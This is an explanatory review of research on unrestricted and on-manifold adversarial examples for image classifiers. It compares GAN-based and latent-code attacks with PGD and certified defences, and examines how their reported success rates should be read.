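# Whether realistic, on-manifold adversarial examples evade defences built against small perturbations

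## What it means to evade a defence, and what counts as realistic

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker picks so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although people would still label it correctly. In the best-known kind, the attacker adds a pattern of noise to a photograph that is too faint for a viewer to notice but changes the answer of an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into fixed categories). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on defences that come with guarantees, traces the subject to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security question and showed that malicious inputs could evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name.

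Most defences since then have aimed at small changes. Their builders fix a distance, then train a classifier to give the same answer for every input within that distance of a given one, or prove that it does. Other researchers search beyond that distance for inputs that look ordinary but that a classifier still gets wrong. They use generative models, which produce new images or sentences that resemble their training data. Several of their studies report that such inputs evade the strongest defences against small changes. How much these results mean depends on what the defence was meant to guarantee, and on who judged the inputs realistic and how.

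### Small changes, and the defences against them

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and a change to the image is a second list of the amounts added to those numbers. An lp norm measures the size of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The lp ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within lp distance ε of it. An lp attack is limited to images in this ball.

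Researchers call such a statement of what an attacker may do a threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built theirs on the l-infinity ball, as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research. To search the ball they used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard lp attack. PGD needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. From a random point in the ball it computes the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss, moves every pixel one small step that way, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

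xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(θ, xₜ, y) )

Here y is the correct label, θ the classifier's weights, α the step size, ∇ the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π the projection back onto the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

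Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In symbols, the trainer looks for

min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the worst change d that the ball allows for one image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to minimise the loss under those worst changes, averaged (E) over the data. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, trains on the attacked images under their original labels, and repeats. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues explain that the method therefore does not guarantee robustness, and that the only way to measure the trained model's robustness is to attack it.

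A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input smaller than a given radius can alter the predicted label. If a network's list of class scores never moves more than K times as far as the input does, then no change with an l2 norm below (top score − runner-up score) / (K√2) can alter the label. With K = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Randomised smoothing instead takes a majority vote of the classifier over many noisy copies of the input and derives a radius from the size of the majority, but that certificate holds only with a stated probability. Both kinds of certificate guarantee that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong everywhere within the radius.

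### The data manifold and latent codes

A 28-by-28 grid filled with random greys looks like static and almost never like a digit. This observation motivates the manifold assumption, which holds that natural inputs lie on or near a set, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. An image of a handwritten 8 has 784 pixel values, but handwritten 8s differ mainly in their slant, thickness and the shape of their loops. Nobody can specify the manifold of handwritten digits exactly, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, a network G that turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). A small change in z should give another plausible image.

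An attacker can then work on either the pixels or the latent code. An attack on the pixels looks for a change d that makes the classifier misread x + d. An attack on the code first finds a z for which G(z) reproduces the image, then looks for a d that makes the classifier misread G(z + d). Stutz, Hein and Schiele ran both attacks in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using the same optimiser and the same limit of 0.3 in the l-infinity norm. For a pixel, that limit is three tenths of the way from black to white, but for one of the ten entries in their latent code, it is a shift in whatever that entry controls. The pixel attack produced changes that looked like random noise, while the code attack removed the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover.

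Staying on the manifold does not by itself preserve the label, because a 5 changed far enough along the manifold of digits can become a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it and the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Since that distribution is unknown, they train a separate generative model for each class and rely on each model to produce only images of its class.

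Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image altogether. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people give to x, f(x) the classifier's label, and T a set of test images. An adversarial example of the older, perturbation-based kind is a member of

Aₚ = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

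and an unrestricted adversarial example is a member of

Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Every member of Aₚ belongs to Aᵤ, and so does every on-manifold adversarial example that looks realistic and whose label people agree on. But a slightly noisy digit that people still accept can belong to Aᵤ and lie off the manifold. Aᵤ also includes ordinary mistakes, such as a test image that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker involved, so we already know that any imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples. An attack can add evidence of how easy they are to find and of whether a defence against small changes makes them rarer.

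### Inside the ball and outside it

In an l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around a 784-pixel image of a digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than 0.3. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.3 makes the largest l2 change the ball permits, 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Shortening the tail of a 9 by turning 20 pixels from 1 to 0 makes an l2 change of only √20, about 4.5, but it puts the image far outside the ball because each of those pixels changes by 1. An attacker could flip 70 pixels completely before the l2 change reached 8.4. The ball therefore excludes differences that separate one person's handwriting from another's, even though it permits a grey haze over the whole image.

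People who publish a defence against lp attacks claim that, for a stated share of test images, the classifier stays correct throughout a ball of radius ε around the image. An adversarial example inside one of those balls refutes the claimed robustness there. If a certificate covered that ball, the proof or its implementation contains an error; if the classifier was only adversarially trained, its measured robustness drops by one image. An adversarial example outside every such ball shows what the claim does not cover, but does not refute it. Song and colleagues, whose generated digits mostly fooled two certified classifiers, wrote that "this does not mean the original defense is broken".

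They nevertheless hold that the uncovered region matters for security, because a real attacker doesn't have to keep changes within a norm bound. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign can also manufacture a new sign, smaller and in another font, that drivers would still recognise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), which set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, likewise calls robustness to small lp changes "necessary but not sufficient". The ball does have a practical advantage over looser threat models. Researchers choose ε small enough for the true label to stay the same everywhere inside it, so in principle nobody has to look at the attacked images. Outside the ball the true label may change, so somebody has to check.

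### Three senses of "realistic"

Calling an adversarial example realistic may mean that people still give it the label the attack assumes (label validity), that it closely resembles a particular original (similarity), or that people cannot tell it from untouched data (indistinguishability).

If a few added pixels of ink close the gap in a handwritten 5, the image remains very similar to the original, but people now read it as a 6. The original label is no longer valid, so a classifier that answers "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues warn against counting such on-manifold changes as successes. Similarly, a generator asked for a 4 might draw a perfectly natural 9. People could not distinguish the image from scanned digits, but the assumed label would again be wrong. Similarity does not apply in this case because there was no original.

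Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) produced the opposite case, images that people label consistently but that need not look natural. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes their experiment on four classifiers that sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, all adversarially trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. The researchers searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, for pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently with high confidence, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". They kept 1,008 images and asked 60 participants to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer with 85.0 to 86.8% accuracy, compared with 48.6 to 51.3% for the four classifiers.

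The average must be near one half because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the participant on each image. It is still informative that none of the four classifiers agreed with participants more often than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because participants saw only two labels, the experiment shows which of the two they preferred, which is a weaker form of label validity than naming the object unprompted.

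Many studies use automatic scores instead of human judges. They use LPIPS, a learned distance between images, as a proxy for similarity, and FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, as a proxy for indistinguishability. For text, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how improbable a passage is under a language model, and treat low values as a sign of fluency. None of these scores measures whether an example's label is correct.

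### Success rates and robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the permitted set. Images that it misclassifies before any attack therefore lower robust accuracy. Attack success rate has no such settled definition. Stutz and colleagues compute it only over test images that the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then flips 450 of them, the success rate by this definition is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

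In that setting, one can convert between the two given the accuracy before the attack. This conversion does not work for generated inputs. To test certified defences, Song and colleagues collected images that the classifier misclassified, had workers label them, and reported the share that received the intended label. The denominator therefore contains only misclassified images and leaves out any search that found none. A rate of 90% means that workers gave 90% of the collected images the intended label, not that the classifier has a robust accuracy of 10% on any set of images.

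Inside the ball, too, an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed. A certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds nearly meet for one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network is proven robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Another model's upper bound fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when evaluators restarted one of the four attacks 30 times.

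### How robust the best classifiers now are

The top entry on that leaderboard reaches 73.71% robust accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%. The second-place entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. The usual radius for ImageNet is half as large, and the strongest of the four classifiers Reznik and colleagues used, a Swin-L network, reaches 62.3%.

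These figures are for the leading models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for CIFAR-10 and 46.69% for ImageNet at the same two radii. The ImageNet models also scored on average 8.52 percentage points lower on clean images than the same architectures without adversarial training.

The best recent deterministic certificates come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled such networks to two billion parameters. These certificates hold for l2 balls, so their figures are not directly comparable with the l-infinity ones.

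| Classifier | Data | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | upper bound, from attacks |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | upper bound, from attacks |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | lower bound, from proofs |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | lower bound, from proofs |
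| LipNeXt | ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | lower bound, from proofs |

An attacker who changes only one colour value of one pixel can shift it by about 14% of its range within an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Within a radius of 1, the largest in the table, the attacker can shift that value all the way from darkest to brightest.

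## Searching a GAN for misclassified digits and faces

An attacker who generates a new image, instead of altering a labelled one, has no existing label for it. Song and colleagues solved this with a generative model that takes a label as part of its input, so asking for a 4 should produce a picture of a 4. They searched the model's latent codes for pictures that a classifier misclassified, then paid people to label those pictures.

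The researchers used three datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, SVHN contains images of house numbers from Google Street View, and CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into female and male. They avoided datasets such as CIFAR-10 because workers would have found the labels more ambiguous.

### The generator and the search

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator g turns a latent code z of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores how real an image looks. The discriminator learns to separate generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that score as real. An auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN) gives the generator a label y as well and adds a third network, the auxiliary classifier, which learns to predict the labels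 of real and generated images. The generator's loss rises when the auxiliary classifier fails to recover y from the generated image. After training, g(z, y) should be a picture of class y for any code z, with different codes giving different pictures.

To attack a classifier f, Song and colleagues froze the generator and adjusted only the code. They chose a source label, which people should see in the picture, and a target label, which the classifier should give. From a random starting code z⁰ they then used gradient descent on z to lower the loss

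L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 )

L₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source))

Here f(target | x) is the attacked classifier's confidence in the target label, c is the same quantity for the auxiliary classifier, m is the number of entries in the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

L₀ falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. L₁ is zero while every entry of the code stays within ε of its starting value and grows as entries move beyond that, so it discourages large changes without forbidding them. It also keeps the results varied, since without it every search for a given digit might end at the same picture. L₂ stays low as long as the auxiliary classifier still assigns the source label, so that classifier stands in for a human judge. This helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and the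 researchers hypothesised that they do. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, they replaced the target label in L₀ with whichever wrong label currently had the highest confidence.

They report setting λ₂ to 100 for SVHN and CelebA but to 0 for every attack on MNIST. The MNIST loss therefore had no term for the intended label, and the search relied on the generator to keep drawing the right digit. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN* that even when L₂ is included, agreement from the auxiliary classifier cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to people.

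A second version of the attack adds a little noise to the generated picture:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The search adjusts the noise variable τ together with z. Because tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel by more than ε_attack, which the researchers set to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. They observed that an attack much like PGD is a special case of this formula. If the "generator" looks up the z-th test image of class y, and λ₁ is so large that z cannot change, the search can optimise only the noise.

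### Two certified classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers whose designers had proved limits on their errors. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer. They derived an upper bound on how much any change of at most 0.1 per pixel could raise a wrong class's score relative to the correct one, and included that bound in the training loss. The network misclassifies 4.2% of unaltered test digits, and no l-infinity attack of radius 0.1 can raise its test error above 35%. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) reduced this limit to 5.8% at the same radius with a convolutional network.

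Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted examples per digit against each classifier, without added noise. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image. They could choose any digit, or "N/A" if the image did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the image's label. In a trial on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the correct label.

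The majority gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images made for the one-hidden-layer network and 88.8% of those for the convolutional network. Song and colleagues reported these shares as success rates beside the certified caps of 35.0% and 5.8%. They did not claim to have refuted the certificates, but an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer called the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a more explicit statement that it was not a fair evaluation of those defences.

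The digit 1 was an exception. Workers accepted only 48.3% of the intended 1s made for the one-hidden-layer network and 57.3% of those made for the convolutional network. The next lowest digit was 7, at about 81% for both. Song and colleagues do not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so many changes that stop a classifier from recognising it also stop a person from recognising it.

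A majority vote can also hide disagreement. Across the datasets, all five workers agreed on roughly 40 to 55% of the generated images. The researchers give no comparable figure for real digits, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the images rather than careless clicking.

### What the success rate counts

The search runs for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the certified tests. If the classifier still answers correctly at the end, the program discards the code and starts again from a new random one. It returns an image only if the classifier gets it wrong, so all 10,000 images in each certified test had fooled the classifier before any worker saw them.

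Suppose the search succeeds from one in 2 starting codes against one classifier and from one in 200 against another. It will still produce 1,000 images per digit for each. If people accept 89% of each set, the success rate is 89% for both classifiers, although one is a hundred times harder to attack. The 88.8% success rate can't be compared directly with the certified cap of 5.8%, because the first is a share of the images the search produced and the second is a share of all MNIST test images.

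Song and colleagues do not report how many searches failed. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the attack on another MNIST network, it took at least two and a half minutes to make 1,000 examples, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD. That is slow, but quick enough for an attacker who needs only a few images.

A high acceptance rate does not require much searching either. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) sampled digits from a GAN that had not been tuned to fool anything and kept those that Wong and Kolter's network misclassified. Workers gave 66% of these the intended label. Training the generator further to fool that network raised the share to 80% and made misclassified images far more common. The second effect was larger, but the acceptance rate does not reflect it because that rate is computed only over misclassified images.

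### How natural the digits looked

An attacker could also defeat both certified classifiers by running PGD with a larger radius than the certificates cover. Song and colleagues did this to test whether their own images looked more natural. PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time against the one-hidden-layer network at a radius of 0.31, and 83.5% of the time against the convolutional network at a radius of 0.2. These rates are close to those of the GAN search. Workers then saw an attacked image next to a real MNIST digit and had to pick out the attacked one, which they would do half the time by guessing.

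| Classifier attacked | Workers picked out the PGD image | Workers picked out the GAN image |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Convolutional | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The GAN images were harder to spot, but workers still found them more than three-quarters of the time, so they were far from indistinguishable. Most of the images had valid labels.

The dataset may also explain part of the gap. MNIST digits have a plain background, on which a large PGD perturbation shows up as grey mottling. Another reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper said that the PGD images just looked like digits with a fuzzy background, and that the GAN images looked distorted too. The reviewer thought a dataset with richer backgrounds would have been a better test.

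### Adversarially trained classifiers

In the next experiment, Song and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained networks. They had trained the SVHN and CelebA networks themselves, and the MNIST network came from Mądry and colleagues. They generated 100 images for every pair of source and target labels, or 9,000 for each digit dataset and 200 for the faces, and had workers label them as before.

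| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | PGD reference rate | GAN search | GAN search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The researchers warn that the PGD rates are not directly comparable with their own. Any wrong label counted as a success for PGD, which made the task easier, but its perturbations had to stay within a small radius, which made the task harder. The denominators also differ, because the GAN search again restarted until it fooled the network. Adding noise made no consistent difference. The 4.4-point drop on CelebA amounts to about nine images out of 200.

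The SVHN result is weak evidence about strong defences, because the network was not robust even to the small changes its training was meant to cover. PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 0.03 per pixel fooled it on 59.9% of images. This may be partly because much of the training used weaker attacks than the test, whose limit of 0.03 is close to 8 on a 255-point scale. For each attacked training image, the researchers drew a radius at random between 0 and 16 on that scale, with small values more likely, and ran fewer PGD steps when the radius was small.

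The generator also had more training data than the classifiers. Song and colleagues trained it on every available image, including the test sets, assuming that an attacker can gather many pictures. The classifiers learned only from the training sets. For SVHN, the generator had 630,420 images and the classifier had 73,257. GANs sometimes reproduce their training images, so the search could have found near-copies of test digits that the classifier already got wrong. These would be ordinary test errors, of which Wong and Kolter's network makes about 180 on MNIST.

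Song and colleagues do not report how far their images are from the nearest real ones. Dunn and colleagues checked this for their own attack by taking ten generated digits that looked especially like the training data and searching the training set for the closest matches. The smallest l-infinity distance was 0.838, more than eight times the certified radius. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for Dunn and colleagues' results, but they used a different generator from Song and colleagues.

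### Does adversarial training make the search harder?

A fairer test of the defence compares the same attack on the same network with and without adversarial training. Wang and colleagues ran the GAN search this way on four MNIST architectures. On one, adversarial training with PGD cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 5.9%, but the GAN search's rate rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. The GAN search also did better against the defended versions of two others, slightly on one and clearly on the other. Its rate fell only on the fourth, from 67.7% to 44.5%, where the training barely helped against PGD.

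In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) repeated the comparison on two MNIST networks and found that adversarial training helped modestly. It lowered the GAN search's success rate from 88.5% to 79.4% on one network and from 85.6% to 75.1% on the other, whereas PGD's rate fell from over 99% to 25.6% and 20.8%. Both groups were presenting rival attacks, which gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the older GAN search worked against defended networks.

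These rates rely only on the classifier's answers, so they can include errors that human labels would catch. Dai and colleagues argue that GANs are very sensitive to small shifts in the latent code, and that a search guided by the classifier's gradient often turns the picture into a real member of the target class. Such a picture is counted as a successful attack even though the classifier is right. Song and colleagues use a worker vote to remove these images from their count. The re-runs may still include an unknown share of them, so the near-equal rates suggest, but do not establish, that adversarial training gives little protection against this attack.

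Training on the generated images does protect a classifier. Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier with Mądry and colleagues' architecture for 300 steps on images from Song and colleagues' attack, and the attack quickly lost most of its effect. The generator stays fixed during the search, so once a classifier learns to label its output correctly, the search finds few images that fool it. When Dunn and colleagues instead retrained the generator after each round of the classifier's training, more than 80% of its images again fooled the classifier, and retraining could still restore the attack after 30 rounds.

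Song and colleagues attribute the success of both PGD and their own attack to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it later receives. Standard training does not guarantee accuracy after such a shift. On this view, which fits these results, PGD training prepares a classifier for one kind of shifted input, and the GAN produces another.

### Transfer to other classifiers

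Song and colleagues tested whether the images would also fool classifiers that the search had not used. They took the examples made for Mądry and colleagues' network, removed those that workers had rejected, and gave the rest to five other MNIST classifiers. The figures below are accuracies.

| Classifier | Real test digits | GAN images | GAN images with noise up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network (attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
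| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, one hidden layer | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, convolutional | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The five classifiers' accuracies can be compared because people had accepted every image and nobody had selected the images for fooling these classifiers. Most of the noise-free images fooled only the network they were made for. The two ResNets, a common type of deep image classifier, still labelled about 93% of them correctly. Their error rate of about 7% is roughly ten times their error rate on real digits, but much lower than the headline success rates might suggest. Adversarial training improved the ResNet's accuracy by only one percentage point.

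The two certified classifiers did worse on the noise-free images than the undefended networks. Both are small, and certification, which often lowers accuracy, may lower it more on unusual handwriting than on the test set. The convolutional network's fall to 63.0% on noisy images is harder to attribute to the GAN, because the noise can reach 0.3 per pixel, three times the radius its certificate covers.

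### Linearity in the latent code

Song and colleagues explain the search's success by adapting an older account of lp attacks. Suppose a two-class classifier decides by a score that is nearly linear in the pixels, s(x) ≈ w·x + b. If an attacker shifts each of the n pixels by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). When the weights have an average absolute value of 1, this is about ε·n, which can be large even when ε is tiny.

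Suppose the classifier's score is also nearly linear in the generator's code, so that s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g. Shifting each of the code's m entries by ε then changes the score by about ε·m, which is 12.8 for 128 entries and ε = 0.1. An ideal generator outputs only members of class y, whatever the code, so a shift that reverses the classifier's decision must produce an adversarial example.

Real generators are not ideal, and the same shift might change the digit itself. The researchers answer with a bound on random linear maps. For a map with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K, a change of at most ε in every input moves the outputs on average by no more than

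εKm + 4εK √( m (m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short code into hundreds of pixels, while a classifier turns hundreds of pixels into ten scores. The generator should therefore be the steadier of the two, and when the classifier's answer disagrees with the requested label, the classifier is more likely to be at fault.

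Song and colleagues acknowledge that this argument needs strong assumptions and that they have not proved it for non-linear networks. A trained generator also differs from a random map, because training makes changes in the code produce visible differences between pictures. The worker votes are better evidence. They clearly support the prediction for nine of the ten digits, but for the digit 1 they indicate that the generator was at fault about as often as the classifier.

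## An attack that stays on a learned manifold, in images and in text

Song and colleagues froze a trained generator and searched its latent codes. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Manifold Preserving Adversarial Learning*, instead trained the generative model and the attack together. Their system takes an image or sentence, shifts its latent code slightly and decodes the result. Because each attacked input starts from a labelled original, the attacker can try to preserve that label and limit the distance from the original. In the abstract of the first version, Dia and colleagues claimed to generate "coherent, and realistic-looking adversaries that can evade strong defenses". In a 2021 workshop paper, *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Examples*, Kariyappa and Dia revised the method and some of the claims.

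### How the attack works

The system is a kind of variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an input x into a code z, here a list of 100 numbers, and a decoder expands the code back into an input. The encoder usually outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes for each input, and training pulls these distributions towards one standard Gaussian, the prior. Dia and colleagues argue that the Gaussian shape is too restrictive and can lead to codes that carry little information about the input.

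They replace the single encoder with M encoders, five in their experiments, and train them by Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). If θ stands for the weights of one encoder, each training step moves θ by a small multiple of

τ(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θ) ∇ log p(θⱼ) + ∇ k(θⱼ, θ) ]

The sum runs over all M encoders. The kernel k is large when two encoders have similar weights, and p(θⱼ) is the probability of the weights θⱼ given the data. The log p term moves θ towards weights that fit the data well, and nearby encoders influence the direction most. The term with the gradient of k pushes the encoders apart so they don't all converge to the same weights. Averaging over the encoders gives a distribution over codes that need not be Gaussian.

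Judging how well an encoder fits the data requires a target code for each input, but the dataset contains none. Dia and colleagues make one by encoding the input x, decoding the result and encoding that reconstruction. This second code is the target for the next update. They also train a small network that turns random noise into encoder weights, so they don't have to store every encoder in memory.

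A parallel group of "attack encoders" produces the shifted codes z′. Dia and colleagues train them in a loop. They take the codes z₁, z₂, … of a batch of inputs and apply the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each code its overlap with the earlier directions:

uᵢ = zᵢ − Σ_{j<i} ( ⟨uⱼ, zᵢ⟩ / ‖uⱼ‖² ) uⱼ

The resulting directions uᵢ are perpendicular to one another. The trainer then adjusts the attack encoders and a set of small amounts δ together, so that

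z′ᵢ ≈ zᵢ + δ ⊙ sign(uᵢ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A further SVGD step realigns the attack encoders with the clean ones, to keep the two sets of codes similarly distributed. Finally, the decoder turns z′ into an image x′, and the trainer computes the loss.

While x′ is farther than a limit ε_attack from the original, the loss contains only the distance ‖x − x′‖₂. Within the limit it gains a term for fooling the classifier. Kariyappa and Dia use a simpler loss that always contains both parts:

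L = λ‖x − x′‖₂ − log P(y′ | x′)

Here P(y′ | x′) is the classifier's confidence in a wrong label y′, and λ is a weight. In this form the limit is a penalty rather than a hard bound like PGD's, so the optimiser can trade it against success in fooling the classifier.

The attack needs access to the classifier while the system is training. The first version of the 2019 paper describes a "black-box setting", in which the attacker cannot see inside the classifier, but the final version calls the attack white-box, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's weights. After training, the attacker runs an attack encoder and the decoder on each image, without needing a separate search.

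### Do the examples stay on the manifold?

Dia and colleagues claim that their perturbation is guaranteed to keep a shifted code on the manifold. They reason that a manifold is nearly flat close up, and that a flat surface contains every combination of its own directions. But the formula uses sign(u), not u. For u = (0.9, 0.1) the signs are (1, 1), which points well away from the line through u. Multiplying each entry by its own δ can turn the direction further away. The codes in a batch also come from 64 inputs that may lie far apart, so their span may not match the surface around any one of them. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the examples stay on the manifold.

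The researchers tested this on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral in three dimensions. They used 1,600 points in four classes, trained the encoders and plotted the codes in two dimensions. The shifted codes followed the roll, but the codes of points attacked using PGD with a limit of 0.3 did not.

The plots favour the new attack because its codes come from encoders trained to keep them close to the clean codes, while the PGD points went through an encoder that was not trained on such inputs. A fairer test would decode the shifted codes and measure how far both sets of points lie from the actual sheet. That distance is easy to measure in three dimensions, but neither paper reports it.

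For the real datasets, the evidence consists of histograms in which Dia and colleagues compared the marginal distributions of clean and shifted codes over a few batches. They found that the distributions "overlap relatively well" and concluded that the adversarial images preserve the manifold. The average size of the latent noise, by their measure, was 0.004 for MNIST, 0.026 for CelebA and 0.033 for SVHN.

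Matching marginals are a weak test. Points spread evenly along the diagonal of a unit square have the same marginals as points spread evenly over the whole square, even though nearly all of the latter lie off the diagonal. In both sets, each coordinate on its own is uniform between 0 and 1.

A more serious problem is that the decoder is trained partly on the attack loss, so it can learn to draw patterns that fool the classifier. The decoded image could then carry a perturbation much like PGD's even if its code stayed exactly where a clean code would be, and a plot of codes would look the same either way. Song and colleagues' generator was frozen, so it could not learn this. The classifier's error rate on clean reconstructions, which pass through the same decoder without a shifted code, would be a useful check, but neither paper reports it.

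### The success rates and their baselines

Dia and colleagues attacked ResNets adversarially trained with 40-step PGD and a limit of 0.3. They report success rates of 97.2% on MNIST, 87.6% on SVHN and 84.4% on CelebA. They counted an image as a success if the network misclassified it, and no human checked the label. They also report a 97.6% success rate against Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network, with a limit of about 1.2.

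They compare the MNIST result with a "publicly known" PGD success rate of 88.79%, for which they give no source. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) present a variant of PGD that optimises a batch of images jointly, and report 88.79% as the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept under that attack. The same figure appears under the heading "Accuracy" on the leaderboard of a public attack challenge run by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). An accuracy of 88.79% means the attack succeeded on about 11% of the test images.

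Plain PGD with 50 random restarts did slightly worse. It left the network 89.49% accurate in Zheng and colleagues' test and 89.62% accurate on the leaderboard, so it succeeded between 10 and 11% of the time. Dia and colleagues probably mistook the accuracy left after one attack for the success rate of another. Kariyappa and Dia kept the 97.2% figure but left out the comparison.

With the correction, the reported attack appears about nine times as successful as PGD instead of slightly better. That would be a remarkable gap between two attacks under the same limit, even allowing for the different network that Dia and colleagues attacked. Researchers submitted attacks on one network to Mądry and colleagues' leaderboard for almost four years, and the best attack left the network 88.00% accurate.

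MNIST pixels normally run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.2 on the change to each pixel permits every possible image, and the attacker could replace a 3 with a 7. If the researchers scaled the pixels from −1 to 1, a common choice, 1.2 corresponds to 0.6 on the usual scale. That is six times the certified radius and more than enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Either way, the limit is far outside the certified radius, so the 97.6% has no bearing on the certificate.

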